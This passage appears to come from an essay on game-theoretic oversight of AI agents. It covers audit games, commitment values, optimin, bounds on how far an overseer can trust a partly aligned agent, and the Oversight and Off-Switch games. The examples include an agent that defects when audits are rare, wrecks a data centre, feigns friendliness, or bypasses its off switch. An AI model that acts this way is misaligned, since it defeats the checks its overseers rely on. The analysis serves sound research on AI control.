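| **Row plays x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **Row plays y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **Row plays z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

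The economist Karl Schlag objected in a reply that a maximin payoff cannot be higher than an equilibrium payoff. Seven answered that this is true of the guaranteed payoff, which is 5.5, but not of the payoff a cautious player receives, which depends on the opponent's behaviour. The cautious player here chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. An opponent that best-responds always chooses y, which gives the cautious player 6.5, more than it would get against another cautious player.

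Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that such examples require one player to have at least three actions and the other at least two, so they cannot occur in the audit game, where each player has two. In some games of this size, two cautious players both do strictly better than in any equilibrium, and this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the payoffs. The opposite ranking, in which some equilibrium is strictly better for both players than mutual caution, also survives small payoff changes but needs only two actions per player. Across all symmetric three-action games in which players only rank the outcomes, neither approach has the advantage overall.

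Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that equilibrium behaviour alone is little evidence of how much a player loses by being cautious. Adding an amount to a player's payoffs that depends only on what the other player does leaves the comparisons between that player's own actions unchanged. The equilibria therefore stay the same, but the guarantee may change. For any equilibrium of any two-player game, they construct a game with the same equilibria in which the chosen equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as before and each player can guarantee their own equilibrium payoff. Two overseers whose agents behave identically in equilibrium could therefore lose quite different amounts by settling for v.

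For a nearly opposed agent, none of this changes the overseer's prospects by more than D. The overseer gets at most v + D whenever the agent receives at least its own guaranteed payoff. To show this, let M and m be the largest and smallest values of u + λw at the scale that gives the spread, so that M − m is D. The agent can always play the mixture that holds the overseer to v or less. Since u + λw is never below m, this mixture guarantees the agent at least m − v in the overseer's units. And since u + λw is never above M, an agent that gets m − v or more leaves the overseer with at most M − (m − v), which is v + D. The bound always applies when both players are cautious, because a cautious agent receives at least its guaranteed payoff. Seven's example has room for a gain from mutual caution because D is 8 there and the payoffs have a range of only 9.

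### Estimating the guarantee by symmetry

A cautious overseer has to know v, but nobody can write out the table of payoffs for a contest as open-ended as one between people and AI systems over future resources. Symmetry may offer a shortcut. If two sides compete for a fixed prize with the same options, under rules that treat them alike, each can secure half of it on average.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* extends this idea to groups of unequal size. Players divide one unit of shares under rules that treat them alike, and the result may depend on an unknown fact about the world. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the shares on average, whatever the unknown fact is. Suppose the coalition has three quarters of the players. It splits into three groups, each as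 large as the opposition, and each group independently copies the opposition's random policy. By symmetry, all four groups get the same amount on average, so the coalition gets three quarters of the shares.

Small coalitions have no comparable guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If a majority coalition agrees on a random number, an outsider has only a 1 in k chance of matching it. The game's designer can therefore bring a minority's expected share arbitrarily close to zero by making k large. Majorities face limits too, since a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that coalitions just short of two thirds of the players sometimes cannot get more than half.

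Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a similar idea for AI, that whatever strategy an unaligned AI system could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with comparable resources have a similar strategy available. If so, people can expect to keep a share of influence roughly proportional to their starting resources, and this share serves as an estimate of v. The name comes from a proof that in board games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

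Copying is harder outside a board game. Taylor's coalition has to know its opponents' policy. If there is no unknown fact about the world, the minimax theorem removes this requirement, because the coalition can guarantee in advance as much as it could get by replying to a known policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if the opponents know the relevant fact and the coalition doesn't. Taylor adds that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so the coalition would have to copy a method for choosing plans based on circumstances, which is harder to identify than an action. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand.

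Symmetry is also of little use for day-to-day oversight, because only the overseer can audit and only the agent can defect.

### The cost of caution when the spread is large

Caution is wasteful if the agent is friendlier than the overseer assumes. Suppose the agent in the audit game has exactly the overseer's payoffs. The overseer could get 8 by trusting it, but a cautious overseer still audits 80 per cent of the time and gets 4.8, a loss of 3.2. D is 8 for this agent, so the upper limit is 12.8, which is higher than any payoff in the game and therefore can't show that caution loses the overseer little.

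Ismail gives an example in which players lose a great deal by being cautious, for no apparent reason. It starts from an unprofitable game in which two players, Alfa and Beta, can guarantee themselves 3 and 4, which is also what they get in equilibrium. He then gives each player an extra action called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player gets slightly less than 0, or exactly 0 if both use it. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched to the trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. But neither player can now guarantee more than 0, and only the trick guarantees that much. Two cautious players would therefore give up 3 and 4 to protect themselves against an action that neither had any reason to take. For Alfa, the new action raises D from about 2.7 to the full range of its payoffs.

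A defender of caution can reply that the overseer needs evidence about the agent's objectives before it rules out an action like this one. Such evidence may be hard to get, especially if the agent has reason to appear friendly. If the overseer wrongly dismisses an action as pointless, it loses the protection that v was supposed to provide. On this view, the overseer gives up 3.2 with a friendly agent to protect itself against a hostile one that looks the same.

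The same reply weakens the claim that the overseer loses little by being cautious. Without an upper limit on D, the overseer can't tell whether settling for 4.8 gives up a little or as much as 3.2, and finding that limit requires the kind of evidence that the cautious approach was meant to do without.

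## The case for counting only the harm an agent would gain from

When the agent in the audit game could also wreck the data centre, losing 1,000 itself, the overseer's guarantee fell from 4.8 to −100. No audit rate improves on −100, so the guarantee no longer helps the overseer choose one. An obvious response is to exclude wrecking from the worst case, because the agent would lose by it, and keep undetected defection, because the agent may gain from it. The overseer then relies on the agent's self-interest but not its goodwill. It can announce a policy under which good behaviour is the agent's best response, or look for a pair of strategies, one for each player, where any change that benefits the agent does the overseer little damage.

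### Announcing the audit rate

Suppose the overseer commits to an audit rate and announces it to the agent. The nearly opposed agent prefers to comply if the rate is above 0.7 and to defect if it is below. A fully hostile agent always picks whichever action leaves the overseer worse off.

| Audit rate | Overseer's payoff with the self-interested agent | Overseer's payoff with a fully hostile agent |
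|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.70 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The agent is indifferent at exactly 0.7, and the 5.2 in the table is the overseer's payoff if it complies. An overseer who doesn't want to depend on that can announce 0.701, which makes compliance strictly better for the agent and gives the overseer 5.196. The commitment value is therefore 5.2, which is 0.4 above the guarantee and within the limit of v + D. Giving the agent the option of wrecking the data centre doesn't change this value, because wrecking is never the agent's best response.

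The overseer also audits 70 per cent of the time in the Nash equilibrium, but its payoff is only 4.8 because the agent complies 60 per cent of the time. Announcing an audit rate slightly above 70 per cent makes the agent comply every time. The agent is no worse off, since its payoff is about −4.7 in both cases.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) builds on a general result that von Stengel and Zamir published in 2010. A player who commits first, to a strategy that may be random, can expect at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, provided that it can break the other player's ties. The leader could announce its equilibrium strategy. If the follower has several best responses, the leader can usually shift its probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the response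 that is best for the leader. The leader can make the resulting loss in its own payoff as small as it wants. The most the leader can expect from committing, called its commitment value, is also at least as high as its payoff in any correlated equilibrium.

Earlier work on commitment assumed that the follower breaks ties either in the leader's favour or against the leader. Von Stengel and Zamir made this assumption unnecessary for most games, but the leader cannot break some ties. Two of the follower's actions may give it the same payoff whatever the leader does, or an action may tie for best without ever being the only best one. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval whose lower end is at least the lowest Nash payoff and whose upper end is at least the highest. Leonardos and Melolidakis use "commitment value" only for the lower end, because the leader can count on that much from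 any follower who acts in its own interest.

In one of their examples, the follower receives 1 from every outcome, while the leader's payoffs are −1 and 2 in one row and −2 and 0 in the other. A friendly follower would give the leader 2, but no announcement can influence an indifferent follower, so the leader can count on only −1, which is also its guarantee. An overseer therefore gains from commitment only if the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

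Randomness matters here as much as it did for the guarantee. The overseer gets 4 if it announces that it will always audit, and 0 if it announces that it will always trust the agent. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in games without certain ties in payoffs, committing to a single action can be best only if that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium, so a leader must randomise to do better than every equilibrium. They also prove that commitment gives the leader strictly more than an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, unless the leader's equilibrium strategy is also its cautious one. In the audit game, the overseer's equilibrium audit rate is 0.7 and its cautious rate is 0.8, so it gets strictly more by committing.

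The announcement must bind the overseer, since an agent that expects the overseer to drop the audits will defect. The agent must also believe the announcement. If it thinks the true rate is 0.65, it defects, and an overseer who really audits at 0.7 gets 4.2.

Leonardos and Melolidakis mention an unsettled objection to the whole approach, that the theory doesn't determine who moves first. The objection has little force in the audit game. The agent loses nothing when the overseer moves first, and it would gain nothing by announcing its strategy first, because its equilibrium strategy is also its cautious one.

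### How much hostility it takes to prefer caution

An overseer who announces 0.7 is betting that the agent is self-interested in the way the payoffs describe. Let q be the probability that it is fully hostile instead. Auditing at 0.7 then gives an expected payoff of

5.2(1 − q) + 4.2q = 5.2 − q

while auditing at 0.8 gives 4.8 with either agent. Caution is better if q is above 0.4. An overseer who thinks full hostility unlikely should announce the lower rate, and one who thinks it as likely as not should stay at 0.8. A compromise has no advantage here, since 0.75 gives 5.0 − 0.5q, which is always halfway between the other two.

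The threshold doesn't depend on how nearly opposed the agent is. The agent in the audit game gains 0.5 by complying and loses 0.5 by defecting, so D is 1. If both amounts are D/2 instead, the agent complies at any rate above 0.8 − 0.1D. At that rate the overseer gets 4.8 + 0.4D from the self-interested agent and 4.8 − 0.6D from the hostile one. A smaller D reduces the possible gain and loss proportionally, so the overseer still needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that the agent is not fully hostile.

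This calculation assumes that the overseer knows the self-interested agent's payoffs exactly. If the agent's preference for compliance is worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, it defects at an audit rate of 0.7, and the overseer gets 4.2 even though the agent is not fully hostile. At a rate of 0.75, the agent complies as long as the preference is worth more than 0.25. This intermediate rate can be a sensible choice, because a small error about the agent's payoffs no longer lowers the overseer's payoff by a whole point.

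### Agreements judged by profitable deviations

Commitment requires one side to move first. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes a criterion called optimin for players who choose at the same time. It starts from a tacit agreement on a pair of strategies, x for the overseer and y for the agent. Neither side has to keep to the agreement. The overseer asks how badly it could do by keeping its part if the agent either keeps to y or switches to something more profitable for itself:

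worst(x, y) = min { u(x, y), lowest u(x, y′) over all y′ with w(x, y′) > w(x, y) }

The agent evaluates the agreement in the same way, with the roles reversed. An agreement is an optimin if no other agreement would improve one player's worst case without reducing the other's.

The definition differs from maximin only in which deviations it counts. Ismail proves that if the minimum were taken over every possible y′, each player would end up with a maximin strategy. Counting only profitable deviations makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because every deviation that hurts one player benefits the other.

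In other games the difference can be enormous. Ismail illustrates this with a game in which each player has three actions (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Centre | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Middle** | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

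If the players consider only definite actions, every action guarantees 0, so maximin does not favour any of them. The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which pays each player 5. If the players instead agree on Top and Left, the column player can gain by switching to Centre, where it gets 105, but the row player still gets 100. Switching to Right would leave the row player with 0, but the column player would lose 100 by doing so, so the criterion does not count that harm. The same reasoning applies to the row player's possible switches. Each player can therefore count on 100, and no other agreement does as well. Middle and Centre pays each player 95, but the column player would gain by moving to Right, which would leave the row player with nothing.

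Random strategies reduce the contrast a little. A row player who mixes Middle and Bottom can guarantee about 4.77. The agreement on Top and Left also becomes slightly less secure, because a column player who mostly switches to Centre can play Right almost one time in 21 and still gain. By this calculation the row player can count on about 95 instead of 100.

The players in this example are far from opposed, since D is 210, the full range of the row player's payoffs. For a nearly opposed agent, optimin can offer only a small improvement. The overseer always considers a best response to x, because either the agent's best response is a profitable deviation from y, or y is itself a best response. The worst case therefore can't exceed what the overseer gets when the agent best-responds to x, which is at most v + D.

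In the audit game, the same reasoning limits the overseer to the 5.2 it can get by commitment, and whether it gets even that depends on which optimin the players agree on. The optimins range from the Nash equilibrium, where the worst cases are 4.8 for the overseer and −4.7 for the agent, to an agreement in which the overseer audits at a rate of 0.7 and the agent always complies. Under that agreement, the overseer can count on 5.2, but the agent's worst case is −7.5, because the overseer would profit by dropping the audits. Both agreements satisfy Ismail's criterion, but a cautious agent would prefer the equilibrium, so an overseer that wants the 5.2 is better off committing to the audits.

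### Guarantees above equilibrium

Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, proves that for every Nash equilibrium of any finite game, some optimin guarantees each player at least its equilibrium payoff, even if the others deviate for profit. No player can profit by deviating from an equilibrium, so each player's worst case there is its equilibrium payoff. If the equilibrium isn't an optimin, some optimin improves on those worst cases.

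Ismail offers this as a benchmark for AI systems in games where the players' interests partly coincide. The score an AI system earns against one partner can be misleading. For example, two systems that always cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma do well against each other, but either would do badly against a defector. His benchmark measures what each system would still receive against an opponent that exploits its strategy. King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* presents optimin as a way for AI systems to guarantee successful outcomes even when other players act opportunistically. The restriction to opportunistic behavior is important, because the guarantee does not cover an opponent willing to accept losses in order to do damage.

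Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, extends the idea to private recommendations from a mediator, as in a correlated equilibrium. A player may disobey a recommendation only if, given what it has just learned, another action would raise its own expected payoff. Each player's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff when the other disobeys in this way. In zero-sum games the new solutions are exactly the correlated equilibria. In other games some correlated optimin always guarantees each player at least as much as any given correlated equilibrium pays it, and sometimes more. Seven's example is this game:

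| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The only correlated equilibrium pays the players 1/2 and 2/3. Seven's mediator instead recommends Up and Right with probability 9/30 and each of the other three pairs with probability 7/30. A column player told to play Left would rather play Right, but switching doesn't change the row player's expected payoff, because the row player is equally likely to have been told Up or Down. The row player never has a reason to disobey. The players can therefore count on 8/15 and 7/10, slightly more than in equilibrium.

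This improvement isn't available in the audit game. No mediator can guarantee the agent more than −4.7, and any arrangement that guarantees it −4.7 leaves the overseer with at most 4.8.

### What the agent has to promise

Ismail sums up the assumption behind optimin in a rule: "Do not harm yourself for the sake of harming others." He justifies it by imagining a contract, offered before the game, that rules out unprofitable deviations. Cautious players would willingly sign it because, in his three-action example, it raises what each can count on from 0 to 100. If they would sign it, he argues, they could also follow it without signing.

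The rule can apply to an AI system that has signed no agreement, because the rule doesn't require the agent to be decent. Ismail notes that because the definition uses players' utilities, it covers even "sadists". An agent that enjoys the overseer's losses gains from causing them, so those harmful actions stay in the worst case. The rule does require that the agent pursue its payoffs and that the overseer know them well enough to tell which deviations are profitable. An overseer who mistakes a hostile agent for a merely selfish one will wrongly exclude actions the agent would take just to harm the overseer.

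A weakness of the definition is that it counts only strictly profitable deviations, so it also excludes harm that leaves the agent's own payoff unchanged. For example, the follower that receives 1 from every outcome never has a profitable deviation, so the overseer's optimin value is 2, the overseer's best payoff. The commitment value is −1, because an indifferent follower might choose any action. The commitment value is therefore safer to use for an AI system that is indifferent to much of what its overseer cares about.

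The rule also leaves out mistakes. An AI system might wreck the data centre because it misunderstood an instruction, even though it would lose 1,000 by its own standards. If no precaution could prevent this, the overseer loses nothing by leaving the action out of the worst case. But suppose a safeguard could prevent it and would lower the overseer's payoff by 1 in every outcome. With a commitment value of 5.2, the safeguard is worth using if the chance of wrecking exceeds about 1 per cent. Whatever that chance was, an overseer who counted only harm the AI would gain from would never use the safeguard, and one who prepared for every harm would always use it.

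### Games that resemble zero-sum games

Game theorists have defined several classes of games that extend the zero-sum case. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that commitment can't add much to caution in some of these classes but can in others, so an overseer would need to know which class its game belongs to before concluding that commitment would add little.

Two of the definitions use a pair of strategies called a twisted equilibrium, at which neither player could reduce the other's payoff further by changing its own strategy alone. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, neither player could increase its own payoff by such a change.

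| Class | Defining condition | Can commitment pay more than the guarantee? | Includes the audit game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly unilaterally competitive | If a player gains by changing its own strategy, the other doesn't gain; if the change leaves its own payoff the same, it leaves the other's the same | No | No |
| A-cooperative | In some twisted equilibrium, no change of strategies could benefit one player without hurting the other | No | No |
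| Almost strictly competitive | Nash and twisted equilibria give the same payoffs, and some pair of strategies is both | Yes | No |
| Strategically zero-sum | Some zero-sum game with the same strategies gives each player the same ranking of its own strategies, whatever the other does | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-tight | In every correlated equilibrium, a player could switch from its recommended action to any other action used in some correlated equilibrium without losing anything | Yes | Yes |

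The result for weakly unilaterally competitive games follows quickly from the definition. Whatever the leader announces, the follower's best response is also the one that hurts the leader most, as in a zero-sum game. The audit game fails the condition because, at an audit rate of 0.75, the agent gains 0.5 by switching from defection to compliance, and so does the overseer.

The audit game is strategically zero-sum, however. Both players have the same incentives in it as in a zero-sum game where the overseer's payoff is 3 for audited compliance and 7 for trusted compliance, and the payoffs for defection stay at 6 and 0. The audit game is also pre-tight, because it has only one correlated equilibrium. Yet commitment raises the overseer's payoff from 4.8 to 5.2. These two classes restrict only how each player ranks its own strategies, while the value of commitment depends on how much the leader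 gains when the follower changes its behaviour.

Leonardos and Melolidakis give a strategically zero-sum game in which the gain is much larger:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Leader plays down** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Down always pays the leader 1 more than up, so the leader never plays up when the players move at the same time. The leader plays down, the follower plays right, and both get 0, which is also the most the leader can guarantee itself. But if the leader commits to playing up half the time, left becomes as good as right for the follower. By committing to up slightly more often than that, the leader can make left the follower's better choice and get about 2.5.

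Equilibrium behaviour doesn't show how large this gain is. In another of their examples, subtracting 8 from the leader's payoff whenever the follower takes a particular action leaves the only equilibrium unchanged, with a payoff of 3 for the leader. But the commitment value falls from 9⅓ to 3, because the leader no longer benefits from persuading the follower to take that action.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

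The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Naming 99 against 100 earns 101, naming 98 against 99 earns 100, and so on down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium, and the only correlated equilibrium, is for both players to name 2.

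By the definitions above, the game closely resembles a zero-sum one. It is pre-tight because it has a single correlated equilibrium. It is almost strictly competitive because, when the opponent names 2, a player who also names 2 maximizes its own payoff and minimizes the opponent's. As in a zero-sum game, the payoff each player can guarantee itself equals its equilibrium payoff, which here is 2.

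The players' interests nevertheless largely coincide, since both would much rather they both name 100 than both name 2. A leader can use this by naming 100, 99 and 97 with probability one third each. The follower's best responses are then 97, 98 and 99, and a tiny adjustment makes it choose 99, so both players expect 98⅓. A mediator can do slightly better by drawing either 100 for both players or 98 for both, with equal probability, which gives each an expected 99. But this is only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the players must agree to obey before they hear their numbers.

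Optimin also selects high numbers here. If both players agree on 100, the only definite number a player would gain by switching to is 99, which leaves the other player with 97. According to Ismail, agreeing on 100 is the only optimin when the reward for naming the lower number is small, and the players return to naming 2 when it is large. With a reward of r, a player could gain by switching to any number above 100 − r. The lowest of these, 101 − r, leaves the other player with 101 − 2r, which is less than the equilibrium payoff of 2 once the reward reaches 50.

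An overseer who noticed only that equilibrium play earns no more than cautious play might treat the other player as an enemy and settle for 2, giving up more than 96. The spread, D, does not support that conclusion, because it is 101, the full range of a player's payoffs. In the audit game, D is one eighth of the range. Both games belong to classes that extend the zero-sum case, but the audit game is the only one of the two in which the overseer has little to gain from departing from cautious play.

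## The case for relying on objectives that are partly shared

As in the Traveler's Dilemma, an overseer can lose a great deal by treating an AI system as an enemy when the two share most of their objectives. Before relying on those shared objectives instead, the overseer needs to know how much worse the result might be than its best possible outcome.

### A limit on what a friendly agent can cost

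The spread D measures how much u + λw varies across outcomes. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a measure of how far two players are from full agreement:

C = min over λ > 0 of [ max (u − λw) − min (u − λw) ]

C is zero when the agent's payoff is the overseer's payoff in different units. Like D, it can't exceed the range of the overseer's payoffs.

A short derivation, the mirror image of the one for D, turns C into a limit. Suppose the overseer announces a strategy x and the agent's best response is y\*. The agent likes y\* at least as much as any other reply y, and u − λw differs by at most C between the two replies, so

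u(x, y\*) ≥ u(x, y) − C

Suppose the overseer moves first by announcing its part of its favourite outcome, and the agent sees this and best-responds. The agent could complete that outcome, and anything it prefers to do instead leaves the overseer at most C worse off. The overseer therefore gets at least its highest possible payoff minus C.

Reversing the sign of the nearly opposed agent's payoffs in the audit game produces a friendly agent. It wants almost exactly what the overseer wants, but slightly prefers to defect.

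| Outcome | Overseer (u) | Friendly agent (w) | u − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, comply | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Audit, defect | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Trust, comply | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust, defect | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Here C = 1, so an overseer who announces that it will trust the agent gets at least 7. It gets 8, because the agent prefers 7.5 from complying to 0.5 from defecting. In the Traveler's Dilemma, C is 8 and a player's highest payoff is 101, which it gets when it names 99 and its opponent names 100. A player who announces 99 therefore gets at least 93 against a self-interested opponent. The opponent will name 98, so the announcer gets 96.

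If the overseer trusts the nearly opposed agent by mistake, the agent defects and the overseer gets nothing. Trusting beats the guarantee of 4.8 only if the overseer is more than 60 per cent sure that it faces the friendly agent.

### Why simultaneous moves break the limit

If the overseer and the friendly agent choose at the same time, the audit game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, the overseer trusts, the agent complies, and the overseer gets 8. In the second, the overseer audits because it expects the agent to defect, the agent defects in expectation of the audit, and the overseer gets 6. In the third, both choose at random. The overseer audits 70 per cent of the time, the agent complies 60 per cent of the time, and the overseer gets 4.8 on average, which is 3.2 below its best outcome even though C is 1.

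Even perfect agreement doesn't prevent this. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Their payoffs are identical, so C is zero. But if each expects the other to choose B, neither gains by switching to A alone, so both choose B and receive 1. Lowering the payoff for both choosing B from 1 to 0.01 leaves this equilibrium in place, so C doesn't limit how much the players can lose.

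A friendly agent's reply to the overseer's strategy x is within C of the best reply, but if x is badly chosen, even the best reply may be poor. The overseer therefore has to choose the right x, and in a simultaneous game its expectations about the agent may lead it to the wrong one. Near opposition doesn't have this weakness, because the upper limit of v + D holds whatever x the overseer chooses.

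By a similar derivation, if a self-interested agent moves first and the overseer best-responds, the overseer still ends up at most C below its best outcome. Either player can therefore move first, as long as the other sees that move before responding.

At most one of the two limits can be informative in any game. For any two positive scales λ and λ′, u is a weighted average of u + λw and u − λ′w, so at least one of C and D must equal the full range of the overseer's payoffs. Often neither limit helps. For the agent with payoffs 10, 9, 8 and 0 in the audit game, D is 4.4 and C is 8, so the limits place the overseer's payoff between 0 and 9.2, but its payoff in that game is always between 0 and 8.

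### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* offers a guarantee about changes in the AI's behaviour, not about the level of the overseer's payoff. At each step, an AI system with a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI then chooses to carry out the proposal (play) or to ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead. The human can't stop an AI that plays, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

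The guarantee is for potential games, in which one common function, Φ, records what each player gains or loses by changing its own policy alone. Each player's expected total reward, V, is then the sum of Φ and a remainder that depends only on what the other player does:

V(AI) = Φ + U(AI), where U(AI) depends only on the human's policy

V(human) = Φ + U(human), where U(human) depends only on the AI's policy

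The main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch doesn't lower the AI's own value, it can't lower the human's. Because the AI's remainder doesn't change, Φ can't have fallen. The human's value changes by the same amount as Φ, plus any change in the human's remainder, which the theorem assumes never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing. *The Oversight Game* calls this the "ask-burden" assumption. An extension covers a series of such switches, provided that none of them lowers the AI's value.

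### The condition that carries the theorem

Without the ask-burden assumption, a potential game offers no such protection. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is a potential game. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player always gains 1 by defecting, so the number of defectors serves as Φ. But defecting against a cooperator also lowers the other player's payoff by 2. That player's remainder (payoff minus Φ) falls by 3, which outweighs the rise of 1 in Φ. Rewards in the Oversight Game may depend in any way on both players' choices, so only the ask-burden assumption rules out a game in which asking is the AI's way of cooperating and playing is its way of defecting.

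The friendly audit game is also a potential game, with the agent's payoff as the potential function Φ. If the overseer audits 75 per cent of the time, the agent gains 0.5 by switching from compliance to defection, and the overseer loses 0.5.

The assumption is strong. In a potential game, when the AI stops asking, the change in the human's remainder equals the human's gain minus the AI's gain. Assuming that the remainder never falls therefore means assuming that the human always gains at least as much as the AI. The theorem's conclusion follows immediately from this, in any game. The potential structure makes the assumption easier to check, because the difference between the two gains doesn't depend on the human's policy.

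One way to satisfy the assumption is to give both players identical rewards, which makes both remainders zero. *The Oversight Game* also proposes a "strict shutdown" protocol, in which oversight always means switching the system off, only the human loses reward by being asked, and the human values the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. In a single round, however, this protocol gives a potential game only if both players value the action equally, though being asked may still affect their rewards differently. Otherwise, if we go once around the four combinations of choices, changing one player's choice at a time, the gains and losses of the player who switches at each step don't cancel, so no function Φ can match them.

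The audit game with the nearly opposed agent isn't a potential game. Any potential game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, at the pair of actions where the potential function Φ is highest, and this audit game has no such equilibrium.

*The Oversight Game* includes two approximate results for players who don't meet the exact conditions. If the human's value and the AI's never differ by more than δ, then a switch that gains the AI more than 2δ also benefits the human. Alternatively, suppose each reward consists of a shared part and a private part no larger than κ. A switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can then cost the human at most

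4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. In a single round γ is zero, and if we choose the AI's units to make κ as small as possible, 4κ equals C. The bound then matches the derivation above, since no change that an agent would willingly make can cost the overseer more than C. For the friendly agent, κ is 0.25 and the bound is 1. For the nearly opposed agent, C is 8 and the bound permits the loss of everything.

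### What a shared reward guarantees

Developers can also train the AI and the overseer on the same reward. The shared reward in *The Oversight Game* subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each act of oversight. It doesn't use the AI's original objective, which the developers may not know.

Under this reward, if any pair of policies avoids unsafe actions entirely, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, because neither player can lower that cost by changing its own policy without risking an unsafe action. A finite penalty can replace the strict safety requirement if every unsafe policy has at least some fixed positive probability of causing a violation. This condition fails if policies can randomise freely, because the probability can then be arbitrarily small.

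Another theorem limits the damage to the AI's original task. If each correction reduces performance on that task by at most ε compared with the AI's usual policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. The limit does not hold if oversight means shutting the system down, unless a shutdown is almost as good as carrying on.

These theorems establish that a good equilibrium exists, but they don't exclude bad ones. Take a single dangerous step with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both players receive the same payoff:

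| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50.0 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is an equilibrium, but so is playing and trusting, because asking is wasted effort if the human never oversees, and so is overseeing if the AI never asks. The game has the same structure as the earlier one with payoffs of 10 and 1, and its inferior equilibrium is a safety violation. *The Oversight Game* cites a proof that players in a potential game who each improve their own policy will approach a Nash equilibrium, but it could be either of these two. The starting point favours the better one here, because the AI gains by asking once the human oversees more than 0.2 per cent of the time.

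### Two experiments with shared rewards

The training runs in *The Oversight Game* reached the good equilibrium. In one experiment, an AI had learned an efficient route to a goal on a grid. The researchers then placed lava at three points along the route and left the AI's policy unchanged. A separate layer learned when to play or ask, and a simulated human learned when to trust or oversee. The human knew nothing about the goal and could only substitute a random action that avoided the lava. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players' intervention rates fell from about 50 per cent to 28.2 per cent.

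When the researchers gave the players separate penalties, 0.05 to the AI for asking and 0.5 to the human for overseeing, violations still fell to zero. The AI then asked at about 40 per cent of steps, and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out tasks with software tools. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each trained separately on the shared reward. The researchers used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing, and they report ten successful runs:

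| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks at risky steps | About 85% | 99.4% |
| "Human" oversees at risky steps | About 85% | 99.8% |
| AI asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Average reward in test scenarios | About −20 | 8.4 |

The models had a favourable start, far from the equilibrium in which nobody intervenes, because their instructions already told them to ask or oversee when a step was risky or ambiguous. The researchers had also set the costs to make selective oversight the best policy. In the smart-lock scenario, selective oversight earns about 21 on average, against −32 for never intervening and −18 for always intervening. The experiment is good evidence that two models with the same reward can learn to coordinate, but little evidence about an agent with objectives of its own, because training gave both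 models the same objective and no people took part.

### The off-switch game

The choice between playing and asking comes from an older model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In that model, a robot shares the human's objective but doesn't know exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Both players receive the action's value to the human if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

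A robot overseen by a rational human never gains by disabling its off switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 6 on average, while waiting for the human's decision is worth 8, because the human knows the true value and will stop the action if it is harmful. The robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This fits the limit based on C, since the human and the robot have identical payoffs and the human moves second.

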